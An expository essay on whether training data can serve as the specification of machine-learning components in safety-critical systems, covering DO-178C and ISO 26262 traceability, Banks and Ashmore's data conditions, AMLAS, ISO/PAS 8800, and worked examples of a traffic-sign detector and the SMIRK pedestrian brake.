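# Training data as the specification of a learned component

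## What does it mean to call training data the specification?

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, precise enough for someone to check the finished system against it. In aviation, road vehicles and other fields where a software fault can kill people, engineers must test a program and also show that each part of it follows from a written requirement, and that the safety requirements follow from identified hazards. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training a model on data. Its developers collect examples instead of writing down the rules that the component applies. Since the late 2010s, some safety engineers have argued that the training data should therefore serve as the specification, or at least contain it.

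Calling training data the specification can be a loose way of saying that data is important, which few people would dispute. It can also be a strict claim that data can do for a learned component what requirements do for code. Judging the strict claim takes some knowledge of how requirements work in ordinary software.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Aviation authorities approve the software in commercial aircraft mainly against DO-178C, published jointly by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for road vehicles. Both start from what could go wrong. For an aircraft, engineers assess the safety of the whole system and assign each piece of software a level from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). The level determines which objectives the developers must meet. For cars, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki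 (2017) describe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, engineers run a hazard analysis, set safety goals to address the hazardous events they find, and give each goal a risk rating from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D (the highest). Every safety requirement derived from a goal inherits its rating.

Developers then refine the requirements in steps. Suppose an assessment finds that an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels that destroy lift after touchdown, would cause an accident if they opened in flight. A high-level requirement might be that the software shall keep the spoilers closed unless the aircraft is on the ground. This describes the software from outside, in line with Romanski's definition of high-level requirements in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries with the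 system. A programmer cannot write code from this requirement yet, because it does not specify how the software determines that the aircraft is on the ground. A low-level requirement does, for example by specifying that the software shall treat the aircraft as on the ground when the weight switches on both main wheels have read "closed" for 200 milliseconds. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) quotes DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information".

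Traceability is the practice of recording the links between these layers so that an engineer can follow them from hazard to requirement to code to test and back again. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, a trace is typically a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement the function implements. With the full set of traces, engineers can find requirements that no code points to, which somebody has probably forgotten to implement, and code that points to no requirement, which may be superfluous or add behaviour that nobody wanted. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook lists the same two benefits and adds that when someone changes a requirement, engineers can use the links to find the code, documents and tests that the change affects.

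A trace does not prove that the code is correct, but Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for the full argument, useful because they force people to think about a justification. Tests add stronger evidence. Developers working to DO-178C confirm that tests exist for each requirement, then measure which parts of the source code those tests ran. Code that the tests do not reach may contain an unintended function, or may indicate a gap in the requirements or the tests.

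### Why the links stop at a trained model

Most of this literature concerns neural networks. A neural network is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations on an input, such as a camera image. The numbers that these operations apply to the input are the network's weights. A modern network can have millions of weights.

Before training, the developers supply a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output people want for it. They also choose an architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers of arithmetic, and a loss function, which turns the gap between the actual and wanted outputs into a single number. Training software runs the examples through the network, computes the loss, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The developers then measure the network on a separate validation set, change the architecture or settings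 based on the result, and train again. After the last change, they measure the network on a test set they have not used before.

Training produces a short, generic program and a long file of numbers, the weights. Tracing the program to requirements is easy but nearly useless, since much the same code would serve a network that finds pedestrians and one that finds debris on a runway. The two networks differ in their weights, which can't be traced in the same way. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map automatically tuned weights to the model's functions. No engineer chose any particular weight for a reason, so there was no reason to record. If a researcher discovered a link afterwards, it probably wouldn't last. Salay and colleagues point out that training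 twice on the same data can produce different networks, and that two networks that behave alike may have very different structures.

The check on untested code fails too. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input ran 100% of a network's code. Developers would therefore meet the coverage objective with a single test and learn nothing about unintended behaviour.

Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is explicit enough for a programmer to turn directly into source code. They keep conventional written requirements one level above it. Nobody can trace or review a network as requirements, but DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the lowest level at which failures still matter to safety, so the network doesn't violate the standard there. This reading of the standard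 is sound, but they don't claim that it extends to higher levels, where the objectives apply and their own analysis shows that several cannot be met. A learned component in a more critical role therefore needs something else to serve as its low-level requirements.

Learned components lack low-level requirements, and better tools will not supply them. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break a function such as recognising obstacles into low-level requirements, they could program the parts by hand and would not need a network. People turn to training when that decomposition has failed, as it did for decades in computer vision.

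### Banks and Ashmore's proposal

The best-known attempt to fill the gap with data is *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019), from the United Kingdom's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Banks and Ashmore started from five general principles for safety software: identify the safety requirements at system level, preserve their intent through decomposition, show that the implementation satisfies them, deal with hazards that the software itself introduces, and build confidence in proportion to the risk. They judged that current practice in machine learning could adequately meet only the first and last, then concentrated on decomposition. They reasoned that because the training data determine the trained algorithm's behaviour, the data can be treated as "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements).

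If training data take the place of low-level requirements, an assessor should be able to examine them just as strictly. DO-178C contains seven checks on low-level requirements, and Banks and Ashmore translated these into nine conditions on training data, numbered D1 to D9.

| DO-178C check on low-level requirements | Conditions on the training data that correspond to it |
|---|---|
| Comply with the high-level requirements | Sufficient (D3); address both normal and robustness behaviours (D5) |
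| Accurate and consistent | Syntactically and semantically correct (D4); self-consistent (D6) |
| Compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer (D8) |
| Verifiable | Verifiable (D9) |
| Conform to standards | Conform to standards (D7) |
| Traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements (D1) |
| Algorithmically correct | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements (D1); contain no bias (D2); syntactically and semantically correct (D4) |

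The first row shows how much the translation changes. An engineer can check a single written requirement against its parent and decide whether it complies, but can hardly do the same for a single training example. Compliance now depends on how many examples the whole collection has and how they are distributed.

Banks and Ashmore illustrated the conditions with a fictional medium-sized drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. The ordinary weight-on-wheels switch is unsuitable for rough ground, so the designers use a neural network. The high-level requirement is that the network classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using four measurements: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. For data, the designers record a suitable light aircraft landing on various surfaces in a range of weather,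 then use a generative tool to expand the recordings into a larger set.

Linking the data to the intent of the requirement (D1) is straightforward for recorded landings, but for synthetic ones it takes detailed knowledge of both the drone and the generating tool. The weather during the recordings can introduce a bias (D2), which the tool then amplifies. Sufficiency (D3) depends on both the number and the diversity of examples, and if the data is sparse for some conditions, the operator may have to restrict where the drone flies until someone has collected more. It is simple to check that values have the right structure and range, but harder to check that they mean what they should (the semantic half of D4), which includes looking for examples that an attacker has tampered with.

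Robustness (D5) means that the data must also cover what the network should do when sensors fail. Banks and Ashmore suggest it is reasonable to expect one of the four inputs to fail at a time, for example an altimeter stuck at 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing, but unreasonable to expect three to fail together. They also distinguish readings that are wrong but credible, readings that are not credible, and no reading at all. Even with one failure at a time, four sensors, three kinds of fault and four flight states make 48 combinations, without counting variations in surface or weather. Few if any crews will fly landings with deliberately broken instruments, so nearly all of these examples have to be synthetic.

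Self-consistency (D6) is the most instructive case. On a very smooth landing in the wet, spurious reflections may make the altimeter read high while both accelerations stay low. The signals then look like those of flight, but the example is labelled "landing". Two examples with nearly the same inputs and different labels amount to contradictory requirements, and more data of the same kind will not resolve the contradiction. The designers may have to add a sensor. The analogy is useful here because a review of the data has exposed a design fault, as a review of written requirements should.

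Banks and Ashmore treated the remaining conditions (standards, target computer, verifiability) as much the same as for ordinary software, except that training data aim at general behaviours, which may not be directly verifiable. Every traditional check has at least one counterpart among the nine conditions, which they thought suggests that the conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. Their short position paper uses an invented system. They trained no network and inspected no dataset, so support for the proposal depends on the strength of the analogy.

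Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson later condensed the list in *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme. They ask that data be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. A set of animal photographs in which the background gives away the species is incomplete, however large it is, because it lacks the needed combinations of animal and background. They also call for a separate verification dataset, which an independent team can use to judge the finished model.

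### Three versions of the claim

People who call training data the specification do not all mean the same thing by it, and some mean more than one thing in a single document.

In the simplest version of the claim, the data are the requirements. Banks and Ashmore wrote this, hedged with the word "abstract", and the York guidance describes data that "encode the requirements". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the same British defence laboratory, treat the functional requirements as "captured in the training data" and compare the arrangement to a MATLAB model from which a tool generates code. Sources disagree about which requirements the data replace. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, from the French industrial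 programme Confiance.ai, allow that in supervised learning the data could count as detailed requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study aimed at Level C, one step more critical than Level D, the datasets represent high-level requirements.

In another version, the specification comes one step before the data. Engineers write dataset requirements, which are checkable statements about what a dataset must contain or exclude, and the data implement them as code implements a design. Salay and colleagues proposed this in 2017, and the same approach is used in AMLAS, a safety method from the University of York, and in ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI safety. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS as starting with safety requirements, deriving data requirements from them, and then generating datasets from the data requirements.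 The paper also explains that this approach is limited in reinforcement learning, because an agent gathers its experience while it trains and there is no finished dataset to specify beforehand. It proposes a set of plans for training, testing and verification instead. Mattioli and colleagues belong in this group as well as the previous one, because they also ask for separate data requirements drawn from the operational design domain (the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work).

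Such requirements are hard to write. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) builds on a template that links every data requirement to a system-level goal, so each requirement can be traced upward. But *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) still calls specifying training data an open challenge, and finds that high-level requirements are hard to turn into requirements on data with current techniques.

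The remaining version is that data, architecture and learning algorithm jointly specify the component. Aravantinos and Diehl argue for it from DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements, which must contain everything needed to write the code. In deep learning the training software "writes the code", and it needs the training dataset, the architecture and what they call the learning configuration: the loss function, the learning parameters and, where it matters, the random seed and the versions of software and hardware. Authors who describe data as the requirements tend to concede the point in passing. Banks and Ashmore note that the learning algorithm and network structure help to dictate behaviour, and Bloomfield and colleagues name learning parameters alongside training data as the source of low-level requirements.

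The differences matter in practice when something goes wrong, for example if the drone misreads a landing on wet grass and its training set contains no wet landings.

- If the data are the requirements, the network has broken none of them, since there was none for wet grass. The error lies between the dataset and the sentence "detect landing on unprepared strip", and a reviewer could have found it only by holding the whole collection against that sentence.
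- If engineers had written "the dataset shall include landings on wet surfaces", the omission is an ordinary defect, and a query on the dataset would have caught it before training began. If they had not written it, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer has a page of text in which to notice.
- Now suppose that wet landings were present, and that two training runs with different random seeds gave one network that handles them and one that does not. Neither the data nor any requirement on the data accounts for the difference. Only the joint version has a place for it.

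The disagreement arises because "specification" can mean either a statement to check a product against or a set of instructions sufficient to build it. In ordinary software, low-level requirements serve both purposes. For a learned component, dataset requirements can be read and checked, but many different datasets would satisfy them, and each could yield many different networks. The full bundle of data, architecture and configuration is sufficient to build the network, but nobody can review it as they would a page of requirements. Data alone serve neither purpose well, because they are not enough to build the network "without further information", as DO-178C expects of low-level requirements, and at any realistic size they are too large to read. For a safety argument, written dataset requirements therefore look the most useful, provided that their users keep the rest of the bundle under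 version control and do not claim that the requirements determine the network's behaviour.

Traceability is split in a similar way. Linking data upward to requirements is feasible but needs care. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of the requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every image in the dataset will be urban and will trace to that same sentence, so the trace doesn't justify including any particular image. They propose an intermediate document that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, to which engineers can link individual images. A later tool from the *Runway Sign Classifier* team stores links between datasets and the entries in a requirements database. It uses these links to produce a traceability matrix and a chart of how well the data cover each requirement, and reviewers then check samples.

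Bloomfield and colleagues state that a functional requirement can be traced to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the network that deal with it. An engineer can therefore show that the dataset contains examples of a condition and that the network passes tests on them, but not that the network handles the condition in general. Ordinary traceability lets engineers look for forgotten requirements and for behaviour that nobody asked for. With a network, the first search still works in a weaker form, but the second has no equivalent because the network has no separate parts that can each be checked for a corresponding requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more testing and with monitors around the component, which is sensible but substitutes a different kind of evidence for what is missing.

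Developers of systems built on large language models have begun to use the word "specification" for evaluation data instead of training data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes teams that encode their requirements as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which they version and run throughout the system's life. The paper calls this collection an executable specification. Because these data are used to judge the model and not to train it, they can serve as a standard to check it against without being meant to explain where its behaviour came from.

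### The objection that a training set is incomplete

Two years before Banks and Ashmore's paper, Salay and colleagues raised the main objection to using a training set as a specification. ISO 26262 follows the V model, in which the left arm runs down from requirements through design to code and the right arm runs back up through the matching tests. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they noted that the left arm assumes engineers fully specify the behaviour of each component and can verify each refinement against the specification above it. This allows a safety argument to run from the behaviour of the code back to a hazard. A training set breaks the assumption because it is "necessarily incomplete". It holds a subset of the inputs the component could receive, and it may under-represent the dangerous ones, which are often rare.

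Even when inputs are small, a training set can include only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256 to the power of 1,024 values, or roughly 10 to the power of 2,466. Almost all of these are noise that no camera will ever produce, but the meaningful images are still too numerous to list. A written requirement avoids this problem because it is general. "Keep the spoilers closed unless the aircraft is on the ground" applies to flights that nobody has imagined. A list of examples covers only the listed cases, and the component's behaviour on other inputs depends on how the training algorithm happens to generalise.

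Salay and colleagues add that training cannot count as verification. The trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so good performance on that set is not independent evidence that the hazard is under control.

They propose writing requirements for the data instead of treating the training set as the specification. A high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete, if abstract, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. Below it, they can write detailed requirements for the training, validation and test data, then verify the collected data against them. Incompleteness remains a problem, so they propose using coverage as a surrogate for completeness. Coverage measures how much of a defined set of conditions the data contain, and is modelled on the measures software testers use to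 design test sets.

The comparison with testing is helpful up to a point. Testers cannot try every input, but a good coverage measure shows them what they have missed. A branch they miss in a conventional program still contains code that somebody wrote to meet a requirement, and that code may well be right, whereas if a training set misses a condition, nobody has given the component any instruction for it. A coverage measure also shows gaps only among the conditions somebody listed, so it would not reveal that the data contain no pedestrians at dusk if "dusk" were not on the list.

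Salay and colleagues argued that some functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", a deeper problem that no improvement to the list would fix. They cite psychological evidence that people's categories rest partly on examples as well as rules, and no one has a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. This explains why no one will ever write a complete specification. It is also the best reason to let examples serve as part of the specification, since they may be the only way to specify that part for such a category.

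They recommend that the standard treat functions differently depending on whether engineers can fully specify them. Where engineers can, the standard can require conventional programming. Where they cannot, it should require partial specifications instead of a complete one. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, developers can use that property to filter out false detections. The standard should also require specifications and coverage metrics for training sets. At the higher ASIL ratings, they doubted that more or better data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough, because the number of combinations of conditions grows so quickly. There they would require protection outside the component, such as redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement signals a possible failure, or a "safety envelope" that confines the component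 to actions already known to be safe.

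## How are requirements on a dataset written and traced to hazards?

A dataset requirement helps a safety argument only if an engineer can trace it both to the accident it should prevent and to the examples that satisfy it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for recording both links. It is aimed mainly at supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its six stages run from the system's hazards to the deployed component, and each adds to an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use.

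### The data stage of AMLAS

Two stages come before the data. In the scoping stage, safety engineers decide what the component must do to keep the system safe, without mentioning machine learning. In one example from the guidance, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. In the requirements stage, engineers turn this into criteria they can measure on a model. In the same example, every bounding box (the rectangle an object detector draws around something it has found) may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. These machine-learning safety requirements must cover both performance, meaning how often the model is right, and robustness, meaning whether it stays right when conditions vary.

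In the data stage, engineers first write the data requirements and a report that justifies them. They then build three datasets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data until they consider a model ready for release. Throughout, the team logs how it collected, processed and extended the data, because many datasets could meet the same requirements and a reviewer needs to know how the team arrived at this one. The team checks all three datasets against the requirements and justifies every discrepancy in writing. Finally, it assembles these documents into an argument.

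The requirements must address the four criteria from the York guidance described earlier, and Hawkins and colleagues give an example of each that shows what can go wrong without it:

- Relevance: a system that reads X-rays in British hospitals should learn only from images typical of the machines those hospitals use. Other machines process images differently and leave different traces in them.
- Completeness: if a car must drive at all hours, the requirement should name the light conditions the data must include, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting.
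- Accuracy: labels must be right, and for many tasks that depends on how people agree on them. In one study of retinal scans, the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced a majority vote among three specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by discussion.
- Balance: DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure learned from records that were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it on women too. Nobody had written a requirement about the sex of the patients.

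The verification data should come from people who look for realistic ways to break the model, not from its developers, who want it to work. If developers could see the verification examples, they could train a model that handles those examples but still fails on similar cases.

The resulting argument is that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues concede that no data alone can guarantee that the model will satisfy its safety requirements, so for sufficiency the team has to show only that the data make such a model possible. DO-178C sets much stricter criteria for low-level requirements. In the later stages of AMLAS, the team trains and tests the model and has to show that it does satisfy its safety requirements.

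### The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800

The data clause of the automotive document ISO/PAS 8800:2024 requires developers to define a dataset lifecycle, according to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The lifecycle is a planned sequence that covers gathering, creating, analysing, verifying, validating, managing and maintaining each dataset. It must allow steps to be repeated, since safety requirements change and faults in the data may appear only after the system is on the road.

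Within that lifecycle, developers carry out a safety analysis of the dataset. They look for insufficiencies (gaps or faults in the data), find their root causes, and ask whether each could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. For each insufficiency that could, the dataset requirements must specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate it. Developers must also keep the dataset requirements traceable to the AI safety requirements. They end up with a defined lifecycle, evidence from each of its phases and from the safety analyses, and a specification of dataset requirements.

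Suppose the people labelling traffic images skip signs half hidden by branches. The insufficiency is the missing labels, and the root cause is an unclear instruction. The effect is that the detector learns to ignore half-hidden stop signs. The countermeasure is a requirement that labellers mark the whole sign even when something covers part of it.

An engineer who works only downwards from "detect stop signs" could easily overlook that requirement, because nothing in the phrase suggests a problem with labelling. Engineers who work only upwards from data faults could repair every fault they think of and still have no examples of a condition that matters. Engineers need to work in both directions, and the BSI example combines them in a limited way by using the four AMLAS criteria inside the structure of ISO/PAS 8800.

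### From a missed stop sign to 52,000 images

The component in the BSI example finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. Hawkins warns that the example goes through the process only once, whereas a real project would repeat it many times, and that it leaves out some of the standard's requirements. The example is useful because it shows every link between a hazard and a dataset.

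The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Hawkins gives no number, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the same example and suggests that engineers could set one by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then divide the acceptable number of misses by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet over the same distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. With invented figures of one miss and 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that chance would be 0.5%.

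The component doesn't see signs, however. It sees frames of video, with many frames for each sign, and other software in the car decides when enough frames agree. Engineers therefore convert the chance per sign into a rate per frame, using the camera's frame rate, the rule for combining frames, and the distance the car needs to stop. The example arrives at three safety requirements for the component:

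- SR1: it shall detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it shall report one with a probability below 1% per frame. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.
- SR3: it shall place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Converting the limit from signs to frames loses information about how misses are distributed. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so at ten frames per second the component gets about 60 frames of each sign. If its errors are scattered evenly, it misses three of the 60, and the car still stops. But a component that recognises 19 signs out of 20 in every frame, and never recognises the twentieth, also scores 95%. It misses 5% of signs, ten times the invented limit. SR1 therefore protects the driver only if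 misses do not cluster on particular signs. They are likely to cluster, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame tends to hide it in the following frames too.

SR2 depends even more on the rest of the car. A drive of 1,000 miles at the same speed and frame rate produces about 1.2 million frames, so a 1% rate would permit around 12,000 false reports. That many is tolerable only if the decision software ignores a sign that appears in only one frame.

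The next link, MLR1, turns these requirements into a measurable target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and accepting boxes with lower scores finds more signs but also raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises that trade-off by averaging precision (the share of accepted boxes that are right) over every level of recall (the share of real signs found). The "mean" is an average over classes of object. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true box enough. Hawkins chose the measure because it reflects missed signs, false alarms and location in one number.

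You also can't always tell from a single number which of the three has failed. For example, a detector might find 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never find the rest. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond, so its average precision is 0.90. It passes MLR1 but misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

Hawkins requires engineers to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the check he describes is to show that a box which fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Engineers need to show the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out fails the overlap test. Otherwise, a model could pass with signs in the wrong place.

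MLR2 requires the same performance across six features of the driving environment: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is obscured, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

In the example, five dataset requirements come below MLR1 and MLR2. To meet them, the team starts with about 52,000 images taken on German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign. It sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing and then validates the data.

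| Dataset requirement | Criterion | How the team validated it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's own camera | Relevance | The car has a different camera, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| DR2: every sign is one found on UK roads | Relevance | The team looked for signs that do not apply in the UK and removed them |
| DR3: each box encloses the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Accuracy | The team trained its labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
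| DR4: equal numbers of each sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: examples of every viable combination of the six features | Completeness | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

The written requirements work here in one respect, because DR2 makes the team address the mismatch between German photographs and a British car. That mismatch is close to the York group's own example of irrelevant data. Without DR2, a team might have trained on all the data.

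The validation of DR2 and DR4 is less convincing when the two are read together. DR4 requires equal numbers of each UK sign, and the UK regulations define far more than 43. Removing German signs cannot supply British ones that were never collected. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes equal by redefining one of them, so the team has met a different requirement from the one it wrote. That may be sensible, since confusing two kinds of wildlife sign is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an honest record would show a changed DR4 and the reason for the change.

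DR1 has a smaller gap. Hawkins notes that DR1 also covers where the camera sits on the vehicle, but the validation mentions only performance and resolution. DR5 concerns combinations of features, but the shortage the team found was in a single feature, rain. The random sample for DR3 has no stated size or acceptable error rate. If the team checked 300 boxes and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the boxes were wrong, which an assessor could use.

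The dataset requirements are also hard to trace upwards. Only DR5 is explicitly linked to a parent, MLR2. Hawkins describes all five as an encoding of MLR1 and MLR2, but a requirement for equal numbers of every sign does not follow from a hazard about stop signs. SR2 has no dataset requirement of its own. Hawkins says the component might mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, yet none of DR1 to DR5 requires pictures of either. The five requirements are examples, and a full specification would presumably have more, but a table of links between the two levels would have made the omission obvious.

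In the example, the team also starts training from weights that developers had trained on images for an autonomous truck, and none of these checks covered those images.

### A traceability matrix for an emergency brake

A Swedish project did publish such a table. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and if it does, the car brakes. To make a complete safety case feasible, the project limited the operational design domain to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

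The hazard analysis identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. This is dangerous too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team refined these hazards into twelve requirements on the machine-learning component: two for safety in general, six for performance and four for robustness.

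The traceability matrix has a row for each of the twelve component requirements and a column for each of the 19 dataset requirements, which are sorted by the four AMLAS criteria. A cross marks where a dataset requirement helps to satisfy a component requirement. Each row shows whether anything in the data supports a given component requirement, and each column shows why a dataset requirement exists.

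In the matrix, the general requirement to identify pedestrians has crosses in 18 of the 19 columns. The four robustness requirements, which cover all situations in the domain and pedestrians' pose, size and appearance, have crosses in the same seven columns. An engineer using the matrix to trace a failure on small pedestrians would therefore reach the same seven dataset requirements as for a failure on unusual clothing. This is a milder form of the problem that Aravantinos and Diehl found when every image traced to one sentence about urban obstacles.

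The matrix also has no column for the twentieth dataset requirement in the text of the specification, that the data contain both positive and negative examples. Traceability is meant to catch requirements like this one, which Borg and colleagues say they included mainly to match earlier work and to forestall questions from safety assessors.

Two rows have no crosses, and the team marked both as unrelated to the dataset requirements. One requires the network to process at least ten frames per second. Its empty row is correct, because speed depends on the network's size and the hardware, not on the choice of images. The other requires that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the component miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. This limits clustered misses, which no requirement in the stop-sign example does. It probably does depend on the data. A pedestrian looks much the same from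 one frame to the next, so a type of pedestrian that is missing from the training data is likely to cause several misses in a row.

The test results support that doubt. On the verification data, the detector alone met every requirement except the limit on false positives. The team had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on development data, but the rate in verification was more than twice the limit. Borg and colleagues had planned for this by adding an anomaly detector, a second network that learns what the training images look like and rejects images that differ too much from them.

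| Requirement on the component | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% of pedestrians identified within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame runs with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector solved the false-positive problem and rejected all the simple shapes that stood in for other objects. But with the detector added, the system missed pedestrians within 80 metres in 2,972 images, up from 210. Borg and colleagues report that the combined system met the requirement on sequences, but they tested it against a limit of 3%. Their written requirement allows only 1%, which the system fails to meet.

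Of the 2,762 new misses, 2,546 show a construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The team had divided the simulator's eight human figures among the three datasets so that no figure appeared in more than one. The development data had a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, but no construction worker, so the anomaly detector probably treated him as an unfamiliar object.

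The split was reasonable as a test, since testing the network on the same three figures it learned from would prove little. But the dataset requirements call for images of all types of pedestrian in the domain and for balance by age. The collection as a whole meets these requirements, but the development data do not, because they contain no children or road workers. AMLAS calls for evidence that each of the three datasets meets them. Engineers should state which dataset each requirement applies to, because a requirement on "the data" leaves room for this gap.

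Another SMIRK requirement is too weak. It requires the data to include examples with different levels of occlusion, meaning partial views of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues had removed the word "sufficient" from the earlier requirements they adapted because nobody can check it. The new wording is easy to check, but a handful of images will satisfy it. In the internal test data, 778 of nearly 140,000 images showed a pedestrian partly outside the frame. The detector missed 169 of those 778 and only 191 pedestrians in the whole set, so almost nine in ten of its misses came from about half a percent of the images. The overall miss rate was still far below the 7% limit, and the team found the weakness only because it had tested partial views separately.

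### Why the requirements are hard to write

Neither example specifies how many images any condition needs. No one can calculate how many rainy images a network needs to reach an "average precision of 0.90 in heavy rain". AMLAS handles this by iteration. In one of its examples, developers find that a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight and collect more of them. The amount of data in a requirement therefore tends to be set after a model fails, whereas a conventional requirement is written before the code. This is workable, but the justification report then depends on tests the team has already run, and the process will not reveal a need for data in conditions nobody tested.

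Figures nearer the top of the chain can also have a weak basis. SMIRK's 93% accuracy threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance that Hawkins and colleagues included only to illustrate the form of a requirement. Borg and colleagues then confirmed by testing that their system could meet it, but an assessor would also want to know why a system that misses 7% of pedestrians is safe enough. The BSI example at least starts from a rate of missed signs that somebody would have to defend.

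Hawkins and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to what they call a semantic gap. A person who drives or makes a diagnosis relies on their own judgement for much of what counts as acceptable, and society holds them accountable for it. Engineers who transfer the task to a model must write that judgement down in advance. Hawkins and colleagues consider it very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment such as a public road, let alone a complete set. They add that developers find it attractive to leave requirements implicit in the data, and that this works worst for rare events, including accidents.

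People who have used the method agree that the early stages are the hardest. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The team struggled most with setting the scope and writing the safety requirements, because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatments together before they could explain how a bad recommendation might lead to one.

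Borg and colleagues counted a detection as a false positive when the predicted box overlapped the true one too little. In their verification data, about half of the 330 false positives within 80 metres were children whom the network had detected but boxed badly. These detections counted against the requirement that the team had derived from the hazard of ghost braking, even though braking for a child is correct. The team concluded that people need training before they can interpret such results. It also found that simulator data are a particularly poor source of negative examples, the objects for which the system should not brake.

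Requirements benefit from review by people who did not write them. The SMIRK team held two formal inspections, in which specialists from the partner organisations individually read each specification, met to compare findings and later confirmed the corrections. The inspection of the system requirements led to two additions, on pedestrians' size and appearance, which the writers had missed and nobody could have identified by looking through 185 gigabytes of images.

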